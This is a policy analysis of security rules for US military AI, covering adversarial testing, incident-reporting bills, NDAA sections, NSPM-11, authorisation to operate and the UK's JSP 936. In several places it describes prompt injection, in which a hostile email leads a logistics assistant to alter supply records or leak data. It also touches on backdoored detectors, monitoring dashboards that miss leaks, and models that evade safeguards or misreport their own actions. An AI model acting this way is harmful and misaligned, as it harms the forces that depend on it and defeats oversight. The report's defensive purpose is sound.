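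Suppose an attack halves a vehicle's speed, so that P is 0.5, while time (T) is 0.4 and cost (C) is 0.3. With equal weights, the score R is 2.5. If the testers halve the time and cost, R rises to about 3.5, which meets the 40% target even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. A cheaper attack is more dangerous because more enemies can afford it, but a commander would need to see P, T and C separately.

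SABER's results were not yet public as of the latest news about the programme. In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks for SABER and take part in field tests. SABER covers only what Bastian calls discriminative AI, such as models that recognise objects or terrain. Its methods may also work for language-model assistants, but its measurements will not apply to them.

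DoD applies its testing manual and its security requirements for AI separately, so a system could pass its performance trials and still be easy to attack. In a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium in April 2026, Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, proposed adding a mandatory stage of adversarial security testing to every AI programme. It would cover poisoned data, altered inputs, model extraction, prompt injection and components from suppliers. The results would go into the document that describes the model's performance, and into a bill of materials that accompanies the model whenever another service adopts it.

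This would close a gap, but Courtney puts the compulsory tests at the first of the manual's three stages, which examines the model by itself. The later stages test the integrated system and its use in operations. At the first stage, the logistics assistant would have no mailbox, connector or database, so testers could measure the model's general resistance to prompt injection but could not test any of the three attack paths in full. The tests need to continue through the later stages, as Bastian's argument about whole systems also implies.

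Courtney would also match the depth of review to the risk. Simple office tools would get an automated check within 72 hours, and weapons would go through the full process. Logistics software would get a 15-day review in which one service builds on another's certification. At present, a service does not even have to look at another's test evidence, so this could avoid much repeated work. But certification at a base where the assistant had read-only access would be weak evidence that it is safe at a base that lets it amend records.

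## Who should collect and act on reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities?

A threat assessment covers one system in one setting, but hundreds of units may use the same model. If one base discovers that an email can make its AI assistant alter supply records, every other base that gives the assistant similar permissions has the same vulnerability. Most of them will not find out unless somebody collects the first base's report and passes it on.

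Suppose 300 units use the same assistant, and each has an independent 1% chance of finding a particular flaw in any month. The chance that at least one finds it in the first month is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A unit relying on its own tests would need 100 months on average. Sharing reports would help less if the units all ran the same tests, because they would tend to miss the same flaws.

An analyst can detect some attacks only by comparing reports. A unit can learn little from one truck that its AI system missed, but if a dozen units report missed trucks with the same marking on the roof, the analyst has reason to suspect a backdoor.

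### The reporting programme in the House defence bill

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a reporting programme for all of DoD. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would make one official responsible for receiving reports, looking for trends and issuing alerts. No federal programme yet monitors AI incidents and vulnerabilities comprehensively, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley Rein (Brown, 2026).

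Under section 1501, a "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system does at least one of the following:

- causes unintended harm to operations, safety or security
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degrades a mission's performance or reliability, in real use or a realistic test
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

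None of these conditions requires an attacker, and the last covers near misses. An agent that exceeded its authority would meet the second condition even if it did no damage. A "covered AI vulnerability" is an exploitable weakness or systemic issue in an AI system or a related component that could have effects such as harming a mission or compromising the system's integrity. This would include a flaw in either the logistics assistant's model or its database connector.

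The official would decide whether each report needs a response across the department, within one programme or only locally. For the first two levels, the official would coordinate measures such as repairs, retesting or limits on deployment. The bill contains no guidance on choosing between the levels. A sensible rule would depend on how many units share the faulty part as well as how much harm it has done so far, since a flaw that has caused only one small error may be present at 300 bases.

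A department-wide finding would also require a written plan of correction, and someone would have to confirm that the plan's measures were in place before anyone could continue using the system. This is the programme's strongest power, but its wording requires proof only that the measures exist, not that they work. A new input filter could pass the day it was installed and fail against the next attack. The official could order a retest but would not have to.

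The section also has no exception for emergencies. A commander may be safer with a flawed missile-warning system than with none, and would need a way to keep using it under temporary safeguards while engineers repair it.

The programme would have to give investigators timely access to logs, system data and information about the model so that they could establish what happened. For the logistics assistant, investigators would need the hostile email, the model version, the commands sent to the database and any record of a clerk's approval. A contractor may hold some of this, so DoD would need to secure access in the contract before an incident occurs.

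### What happened to the proposal

On 15 June the full committee reported a version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that kept a programme of the same name, renumbered as section 1502. The House passed its bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the House bill and its own.

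The programme was in the House committee's bill, but it may not have survived the negotiations. The research provisions in the negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), include the committee's pilot on automated data security for AI but not its pilot on technology to prove that a human authorised a consequential action. The negotiated text was not yet law on 9 December, when Myers (2026) called it a draft in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*.

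### Reports from large suppliers

A Senate bill would require AI companies to report incidents and vulnerabilities. In October 2026 Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed rules for companies with DoD AI contracts worth $100 million or more. Vincent reports that these companies would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. They would also have to disclose who has access to the weights and describe past cases of models evading safeguards or acting without a prompt. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information is still accurate and complete.

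The fixed deadlines improve on the House programme, which specifies only that reports be "prompt". But the seven days begin when the company discovers that an issue is material, so a slow internal review could delay a warning by weeks. The 90-day certification may also lag behind the technology. Anthropic announced a successor to Claude Fable 5.1 after about two months, so a company could release and replace a model between certifications. The shorter deadlines would still apply to any serious problem the company found.

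The $100 million threshold exempts small firms from the paperwork, but it also excludes many suppliers an attacker might choose. LiteLLM, the open-source tool that attackers compromised twice in 2026, is a component that other companies build into their products. The company that wrote the logistics assistant's connector might have a contract worth a few thousand dollars. The House programme would cover more of these cases, because it protects reports made by subcontractors at any tier.

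The two bills would work better together than either would alone, because a developer is more likely to notice that someone has stolen its weights, and a military unit is more likely to notice that a model has given bad advice during an operation.

### Would the Minab school strike count as an AI incident?

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike in February killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. DoD had not released its findings by 26 November.

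There is much stronger evidence for the deaths and for Maven's use in the campaign than for AI having any part in choosing the school. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

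An error without an attacker would clearly count under section 1501. The harder question is whether an AI system "causes" harm when a person approves the strike. The answer depends on what investigators find:

| Possible finding | Would it be a covered incident? |
|---|---|
| A model mislabelled the school or recommended it as a target | Probably, although a lawyer could argue that the officer who approved the strike caused the harm |
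| The software accurately displayed an outdated record | Unclear, because the fault was in the data and the bill does not define "AI system" |
| The software worked as intended, but officers skipped checks they should have made | Unclear, because the fault was in how people used it |
| No AI output influenced the choice of target | No |

The near-miss clause could settle some of the unclear cases. Software that presents old records without showing their age could foreseeably lead to a wrongful strike, whether or not it led to this one. Over-reliance is harder to fit into the definition, because the software may not be at fault.

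A better rule would require a report whenever an AI output may have influenced a decision that caused serious harm, and leave investigators to determine the cause. If units report only after establishing that AI was to blame, the report may come too late to help others. Almost nine months after the Minab strike, DoD had published no finding. An early report could have preserved the logs and alerted other units to check the dates on their target records, without blaming the software or the officers.

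The case also shows why supplier reports are not enough. Amodei's statement suggests that a developer may not know how a military used its model in a particular operation, and the Banks and Gillibrand bill could not make a company report something it had no way to see.

### Compulsory reports and protected voluntary ones

American aviation created its best-known reporting system after a TWA airliner hit a mountain in December 1974 on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

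Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will normally not penalize it, subject to some conditions. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must separately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident immediately.

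Aviation requires reports of serious events that are hard to hide, and protects people who voluntarily report mistakes that only they may know about. The same division would suit military AI. DoD can compel a unit to report a wrongful strike or a leaked file, but it can't easily make an analyst admit to accepting an AI assistant's summary without reading the document. Such admissions matter because they may be the first sign of a dangerous habit.

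Section 1501 combines the two approaches but protects people who report less than aviation does. It would require prompt reports of all covered incidents and vulnerabilities, and create a protected channel for service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors. DoD could not punish anyone who reports in good faith "on the basis of that report alone". Brown warns that this may protect contractors less than they hope. For example, a clerk who reported pasting restricted material into an outside chatbot might still face discipline if investigators found the same evidence in the computer's logs. A waiver for honest mistakes, like the FAA's, would give the clerk a better reason to come forward.

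Brown also suggests that contractors may become reluctant to share unfinished models with DoD if broad reporting rules apply to them. The concern is reasonable, because developers test prototypes to find faults. DoD could let developers record routine test failures locally and require a central report only when a flaw also affects a system in use or a component that other programmes share.

AI incidents can be harder to notice than near misses in aviation. A pilot usually knows about a near miss, but the supply officer whose assistant leaked a list of grounded aircraft saw only a harmless note about a delivery date. Reports from people therefore have to be combined with automated checks of what agents do. Voluntary reports are also a poor measure of how often incidents happen. If the number of reports doubles in a year, the systems may have become less safe, or staff may have become more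 willing to report. The annual reports to Congress that section 1501 would require from 2027 to 2031 would need to distinguish between these explanations.

### A central office, the services and the NSA

Central reporting could produce more reports than one office can read. If one in 1,000 of GenAI.mil's roughly 500,000 near-daily users reported something each day, the office would receive 500 reports. At half an hour each, reading them would take 250 hours a day, the full-time work of about 31 people. Most of the reports would probably concern ordinary errors, such as an invented regulation in a draft memo.

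Units and services should deal with minor errors themselves and send the central office a count of them. They also need the authority to switch off a tool at once, because a base whose AI assistant is leaking data cannot wait for officials in Washington to classify the problem. But a base commander can't see whether other bases have the same flaw and has no power over a supplier that serves all of them, so the central office should make decisions that involve other bases or the supplier. Units should report any serious flaw in a shared model or component to that office, even if they have already solved the problem locally.

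The office should also be independent of those trying to deploy AI quickly. NASA is a good recipient for pilots' reports partly because it doesn't regulate or employ them. Section 1501 lets the Secretary choose the official. The same subcommittee proposed that DoD's chief digital and AI officer build a process for deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. If that officer also received the incident reports, every decision to suspend a model would count against the officer's own target.

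The NSA's AI Security Center has relevant expertise, but it would make a better adviser to the central office than a replacement for it. Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the centre in September 2023 to protect AI used in national security, drawing on what the agency learns about foreign threats. It has issued guidance with other American agencies and with allies, including the 2025 advice on securing AI data. It could recognise that an odd email found at one base resembles the work of a particular intelligence service, which the base could not do alone. It is less suited to judging errors that involve no enemy, such as an outdated target record.

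Executive Order 14409 provides for a clearinghouse and for classified testing. A clearinghouse combines findings from organisations that do not normally share them, so that a developer's discovery and a military unit's unexplained error can lead to a single warning. Classified testing lets the government test models with secret attack methods or realistic military data that it could not show to the public. The government still needs reports from the field, because testers can miss a flaw that appears only when a model uses a particular unit's tools and records.

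### When to warn allies and civilian users

A list of unfixed flaws in military AI would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. Publishing a working attack before a fix exists could also help less capable enemies. But secrecy leaves other users exposed to an attacker who already knows about the flaw, and many models that DoD uses also serve hospitals, banks and allied forces. A flaw that DoD finds in one supplier's model may also be relevant to that supplier's competitors.

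The NSA faces a conflict here because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. A flaw in a model that an adversary uses may be worth keeping secret for espionage. Through the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several agencies weigh whether to tell a software maker about a newly discovered flaw or keep it secret. The NSA provides the secretariat for this process, whose rules have been public since 2017. The rules predate today's AI assistants, and officials would have to decide how to apply them to a weakness that spans many models and that no single company can fix.

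Civilian channels for such warnings are still developing. The public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, gives each known software flaw a number so that everyone knows which flaw a warning concerns. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a plan to write CISA's role in the catalogue into law after a contracting failure in 2025. The catalogue works well for a flaw in a particular product, such as EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot, but less well for a phrasing that hijacks nine different models.

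Congress has considered both voluntary and compulsory reporting for civilian AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws, in consultation with CISA. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar national hub for AI failures, accidents and security breaches. A separate House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. The reports would cover dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. If both this bill and the Banks and Gillibrand bill passed, a company whose weights were stolen might have to tell two departments, so a common form would save time during an emergency.

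DoD can often warn people without revealing how an attack works. It could give the supplier full details immediately, tell allies which model versions and settings are unsafe, and inform the public once a fix is available. If no fix is likely, it can still advise users to remove an assistant's ability to send messages or change records. A public warning is less suitable for a flaw in a detector that only DoD and one ally use, because civilians would gain nothing from it and an enemy might learn how to hide its vehicles. The ally still needs to know, since its forces may be relying on the detector.

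## What do United States law and defence policy require?

The United States has no single set of rules for the security of military AI. Acts of Congress bind DoD, and can bind its suppliers through the contracts they sign. A presidential memorandum binds executive agencies until a president replaces it. DoD's directives and instructions bind its staff, while its guides contain advice that staff can adapt. The broadest requirements come from the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Most of its AI security provisions require DoD to write rules, so they do not yet specify exactly what a base commander or a software company must do.

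### A security policy for the whole department

Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The text, archived in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), lists seven threats the policy must address: model tampering, malicious code in saved model files, data leaks, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply chain attacks. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, cover a system's whole life, and require staff training on weaknesses specific to AI.

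This list of seven threats leaves out evasion attacks, so it suits language models better than models that detect objects. The policy must make systems resilient against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", but an enemy who evades detection by painting a pattern on a truck has not manipulated the system. DoD can still include evasion, since the seven threats are only examples. If it does not, the policy could comply with the law and do little to protect the models that identify vehicles.

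Section 1512 also ordered a review of DoD's existing AI security practices, with a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps and assess the risks from authorised and unauthorised AI software, including foreign models. It must also evaluate commercial security tools and set out what further powers or money DoD needs. Oddly, the policy was due 76 days before the report on the gaps it should fill. DoD could avoid this problem by doing the review early or by revising the policy afterwards.

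### Security standards for suppliers

Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI that DoD buys. The Secretary must then write the standards into the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the rulebook for DoD contracts, or take similar action. Companies that want the contracts would have to meet the standards.

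AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) defines "covered" technology as any AI or machine-learning system that DoD acquires, along with all the components involved in developing and deploying it. The components include source code, model weights, development data, details of the methods and algorithms, and software for evaluating the system's trustworthiness. The standards could therefore protect a developer's original copy of the weights as well as the copy on DoD's network.

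The standards would bind any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts this technology under an agreement with DoD. They would clearly cover the four frontier AI companies that, Vincent reports, won DoD contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each. The company that wrote the logistics assistant's connector has no agreement with DoD if it sells the connector to a larger contractor, so the standards would apply to it only if contractors had to pass them on to their own suppliers. The developers of a free tool such as LiteLLM may have no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

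Security must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy. The framework must prioritise the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest the most skilled attackers. Its strictest requirements for these systems must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and command of forces. The act does not list the measures this requires. The required protection cannot yet be RAND's SL5, which was still not achievable in March 2026.

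The Secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the security benefits. In the invented example of the logistics assistant, read-only access cut the expected loss by about 4.5 to 85 aircraft-days a year, even if attackers switched to stealing data. Suppose a similar requirement delayed the assistant by three months, and each month without the assistant meant ten lost aircraft-days, or 30 in total. The requirement would take just over four months to make up for this loss at the high estimate and more than six years at the low estimate.

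Such wide ranges give officials room to justify almost any decision. The harm from a delay is also easier to see than an attack that was prevented, so this duty may favour speed unless assessors put as much effort into estimating the benefits of security as its costs. However, the act calls for a transparent comparison, which would help outsiders notice if it is one-sided.

The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *CMMC for AI?* (2026) that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. DoD only had to update Congress on its progress by 16 June 2026. The firm compared the framework with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), DoD's scheme for checking contractors' cybersecurity, which began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and was only just taking effect. If the AI standards also took six years, suppliers would not have to meet them until the end of 2031.

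### The pause in CMMC

Congress wants the section 1513 framework to extend existing schemes such as CMMC where feasible. Level 2 of CMMC follows NIST's standard for protecting controlled unclassified information, as Cummings (2026) explains in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*. In CMMC's first phase, contractors could assess themselves. The second phase would have required many of them to pass an independent assessment from 10 November 2026.

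DoD suspended that second phase in July. According to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), government research suggested that the phase would drive many businesses out of defence work, and officials said the pause was meant to reduce red tape, not cybersecurity. A task force had 60 days to recommend reforms. Contractors must still protect sensitive information. DoD can still require self-assessments, according to *CMMC* (Alspach, 2026), and it can also send its own evaluators.

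DoD received more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of them in favour of the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Companies that disliked the requirements had the most reason to respond, so this is weak evidence about whether the assessments improve security. DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wanted a more dynamic scheme that relied less on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

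In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, who did the chief information officer's job before Davies, argued against loosening the standard. *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Florida assessment firm sued DoD in December. The firm says DoD bypassed public rulemaking when it paused the independent checks. It has a financial interest in those checks, but that does not affect whether DoD followed the correct procedure.

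The pause has a limited effect on AI security. A full CMMC assessment would check things like access controls, which make it harder to steal model weights or tamper with training data, but it would not test whether a contractor's model follows instructions hidden in an email. DoD also does not have to wait for the reforms, since section 1513 lets it put AI requirements directly into contracts. But officials who have just suspended one set of outside checks because of their cost may be reluctant to impose another.

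### Training and the assessment of models

Section 1515 gives DoD a year to add the particular security challenges of AI to the cybersecurity training that every service member and civilian employee must take, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025). The deadline is 18 December 2026. The section is one sentence long and does not specify what staff should learn about these challenges. A clerk who uses the logistics assistant would benefit most from knowing that the assistant may follow instructions contained in an email, and that its reports of its own actions may be wrong.

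DoD has separately made AI a mandatory part of training for its cybersecurity specialists, a change Vincent (2026) reported in November in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*. It applies to a workforce of about 240,000 that is 24,000 people short. The new requirement does not satisfy section 1515, which also covers the many staff who use AI but do not work in cybersecurity.

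Section 1533 requires DoD to set up a cross-functional team by June 2026 to develop a department-wide framework for assessing models, which is due in June 2027, according to WilmerHale. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the framework will apply to models already in use, and DoD must also write guidelines for buying future ones. Common assessments could help bases compare results, though a model's score does not cover the tools connected to it.

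The analysis site Lawfare warns that DoD's emphasis on speed may make the framework less safety-oriented than the text of the law suggests. It sees more agreement on cybersecurity, because Defense Secretary Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using AI securely.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration and applies to DoD, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. They must follow it as far as the law and their budgets allow, but nobody can sue to enforce it.

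The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires these agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended use. The radar model that a few well-placed reflectors fooled might count as reliable but not robust. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct the system. These definitions include no minimum scores, so they do not specify how robust a detector must be before a unit can use it.

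Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary has the capability, without the government's knowledge and approval, to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that missions depend on. The rule applies to what a supplier could do, whatever its intentions. A supplier would comply easily if the model ran on DoD's own servers and the supplier had no access to that copy. An online service is harder to fit under the rule, because its operator can normally change or switch off the model at any time. A contract can forbid that, but the operator would still have the technical ability.

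A security fix could also count as a material modification, so each one might have to wait for approval. DoD could approve narrow classes of urgent fixes in advance, such as updates to input filters.

No agency can fully meet the rule as it applies to adversaries. An enemy can degrade a detector with a printed pattern that hides a truck, and no contract can remove that capability. In practice, agencies will have to treat this part of the rule as a goal.

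To enforce the rule, the memorandum requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year for reasons such as operational needs or testing, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

Other provisions gave the government until 3 September 2026, 90 days after the signing, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex and an update to DoD's directive on autonomous weapons, and to plan a test range for national security AI. DoD and the intelligence agencies had until 3 October, 120 days after the signing, to write a joint strategy with baseline AI security practices and submit standard testing methods. The same deadline applied to faster procurement of the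 most advanced models from several suppliers. Agencies might therefore have to speed up their purchases before they had common security practices to apply to them.

### How people read the memorandum

Supporters and neutral observers both stress the memorandum's push for speed. The memorandum blames earlier bureaucracy for slow adoption and dependence on single suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the memorandum the administration's most comprehensive statement on military and intelligence AI, and describes a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that the memorandum is also meant to protect AI from foreign theft and manipulation.

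Two experts gave the memo a mixed assessment in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. According to a Fudan University summary, the council linked the rule on suppliers directly to DoD's dispute with Anthropic. The rule supports DoD's position but would not prevent another such dispute, because a supplier could still refuse a contract or withhold the next version of its product.

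Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn the memorandum's principles into contract terms. Companies will want those terms to be precise, because the memorandum does not define a "pattern of conduct". A supplier that repeatedly delayed an update for safety testing might worry that DoD would treat the delays as such a pattern.

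The sharpest criticism came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible for preventing it, but EPIC's objection still has merit because anyone harmed by a breach would have to rely on other laws. The memorandum's security requirements are stricter than its emphasis on speed suggests, but the protection they provide depends on the testing methods and baseline practices that agencies adopt.

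### Authorisation to operate

DoD requires an authorisation to operate before the air base can switch on its logistics assistant, even if the model has passed a test. In this authorisation, a named official formally accepts the system's security risk. DoD Instruction 8510.01, which is binding, sets out the process. It follows NIST's seven steps: prepare, categorise the system, select controls, put them in place, assess them, authorise the system and monitor it.

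For the logistics assistant, staff would first rate how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. The ratings determine a starting set of controls from a catalogue that was written for national security systems but that DoD applies to all its systems. Assessors then check whether the controls work. The authorising official receives their findings, the test results and a list of unresolved weaknesses, and decides whether the base may use the system.

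The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains that staff assess an AI model separately and add the evidence to the authorisation package for the servers or cloud service that host it, so the model does not get its own authorisation. The guide compares this hosting layer to a "security wrapper" because it supplies functions such as monitoring. A base that wanted to run the same model on its own servers could reuse the evidence about the model, but would need an authorisation that covers those servers.

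If scans find serious flaws in the hosting layer, administrators fix them and data specialists retest the model, because changes to the surrounding software can affect its performance. If administrators cannot fix a flaw before deployment, the authorising official can refuse permission or accept the risk and record the flaw in a "plan of action and milestones", a document that tracks each weakness until it is resolved.

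This plan works well for a server that needs a patch next month, but less well for prompt injection. No known patch removes prompt injection, so the entry could stay open for as long as the base uses the assistant. A better plan would record a limit on the damage, such as read-only access to the supply database, and require the official to reconsider the risk if anyone wants to lift that limit.

### Continuous monitoring

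In September 2025 DoD announced a replacement for this process, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The Department of War (2025) said that the old framework relied too much on static checklists and manual work. The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Staff switch on automated monitoring when they bring a system into service, and dashboards then alert them to threats. DoD aims to keep each system's authorisation continuously up to date and rely less on assessments that describe a single moment. It also wants units to reuse each other's assessments.

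This is attractive because a developer may release several versions of a model in the time one authorisation takes. Automated checks could quickly show whether a new version has changed the assistant's permissions or performs worse on a fixed set of hostile emails.

But a dashboard shows only what its designers chose to measure. It would probably flag an unknown program on the server, but might log a leaked list of grounded aircraft as an ordinary email from an authorised account. To detect the leak, it would need to record what the assistant looked up, what it sent and what the officer had asked for. The announcement does not require this kind of record for AI.

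It is also unclear how far the construct has replaced the old rules. Akin Gump's *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025) describes it as replacing the older framework but not CMMC. Yet CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), an official list of policies dated six weeks after the announcement, still included Instruction 8510.01. A programme manager could not then have assumed that the old duties had ended.

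### The AI tailoring guide

DoD's July 2025 tailoring guide adapts the authorisation process to AI. It relies heavily on MITRE ATLAS, and its tables match threats to security controls at the design, development, deployment and monitoring stages. This lets a team look up the threats that matter at its current stage without searching a general catalogue of controls.

In the design stage, which includes buying components, the guide warns of poisoned datasets, compromised hardware and tampered commercial products. It recommends documenting where data came from and writing security standards into contracts. During development, threats include unauthorised access, injection, evasion and attempts to work out what was in the training data. Controls include limits on data access, integrity checks on the model, code reviews and audit logs. Before and during use, teams apply DoD's standard security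 settings to the surrounding software and watch for new weaknesses. The guide also discusses retiring a system but has no threat table for that stage, even though a discarded copy of the weights can still help an enemy.

The listed controls are optional, and stakeholders select those that are appropriate and feasible. Each DoD organisation also sets its own tolerance for risk. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but owners should use it when they update a system or review it annually. Every system must still be assessed and authorised, and teams must document their departures from the standard controls.

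This flexibility is justified because a detector on an isolated network does not need an email filter, and a fixed list written in 2025 would already fail to cover some newer attacks on agents. But it also means two bases could secure the same assistant very differently while both following the guide. A team under pressure to deliver might decide that an expensive control was not "feasible". The authorising official can reject that decision if they know enough about AI to recognise what is missing.

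### What DoD has delivered

The public record is incomplete, partly because Congress did not require DoD to publish most of these documents. The table shows the main duties under the 2026 act and what was publicly known by early December 2026.

| Duty | Deadline | Who must receive it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security policy (section 1512) | 16 June 2026 | DoD staff | No public copy readily available |
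| Progress update on supplier standards (section 1513) | 16 June 2026 | Congressional defence committees | No public copy readily available |
| Report on security practices (section 1512) | 31 August 2026 | Armed services committees | No public copy readily available |
| Supplier standards (section 1513) | None | DoD and its suppliers | No public copy readily available |
| Revised staff training (section 1515) | 18 December 2026 | All service members and civilian staff | Not yet due |
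| Model assessment framework (section 1533) | June 2027 | DoD staff | Not yet due |

None of this proves that DoD missed a deadline. DoD may have sent the report to the committees without announcing it, since it would probably keep a list of gaps in military networks secret. *Binders won’t stop bullets*, a July opinion article in the Washington Examiner, noted that the date for the section 1513 update had passed but did not report that the update was missing. Suppliers will eventually have firmer evidence, because any new security duty has to appear in their contracts.

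DoD has published one binding set of rules that covers part of what section 1512 requires. Its September 2026 instruction on software treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" that must pass the same reviews and security tests as code written by people. Harper reports that teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Such records would help DoD trace a compromised model. DoD organisations must also set risk requirements for each use of AI and monitor its performance. However, the instruction is mainly about software development and is not the full policy that section 1512 requires.

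Understaffing may limit what these rules achieve. GAO reported in October 2026 that workforce and coordination problems hampered DoD's oversight of responsible AI, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. DoD had reported 378 uses of AI by then. The office does not have to secure every system itself, but three people could do little to check whether hundreds of teams had made sensible choices.

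## What have other governments, alliances and standards bodies adopted?

Some other governments and alliances have their own rules for military AI, and standards bodies have written technical requirements that armed forces could adopt. Useful points of comparison are whom each one binds, whether it covers military systems, whether it names attacks specific to AI, and who checks compliance.

### Britain's directive on dependable AI

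The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, binds the ministry's staff at every stage of a system's life, from early research to disposal, and applies to suppliers through their contracts. Ministry teams must require suppliers to show that they are competent and to justify their confidence in any outside software they build on.

The directive requires teams to analyse the security threats to a system, including threats to the data used to develop it. It recommends, but does not require, that they also cover the development environment and the supply chain. It names data poisoning and misleading inputs, which include evasion attacks. Teams must also record where training data came from, classify a model at least as highly as that data, and report every known remaining weakness to the person who owns the risk.

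JSP 936 does not mention prompt injection, and one of its exclusions could leave a gap in its coverage of that risk. Common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot are outside its scope if "the risk associated with the resulting material is low". This condition concerns what the tool writes, but the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot was dangerous because of what the tool could read and send. The ministry's general security rules still apply to such tools.

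The UK Ministry of Defence requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that that organisation's AI projects have suitable assurance. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with such an officer, including the Army, Navy and Air Force. The officers do not test or certify systems themselves. Each organisation sends a yearly statement, backed by auditable evidence, to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. That official or a minister must also approve any project whose ethical risk is critical.

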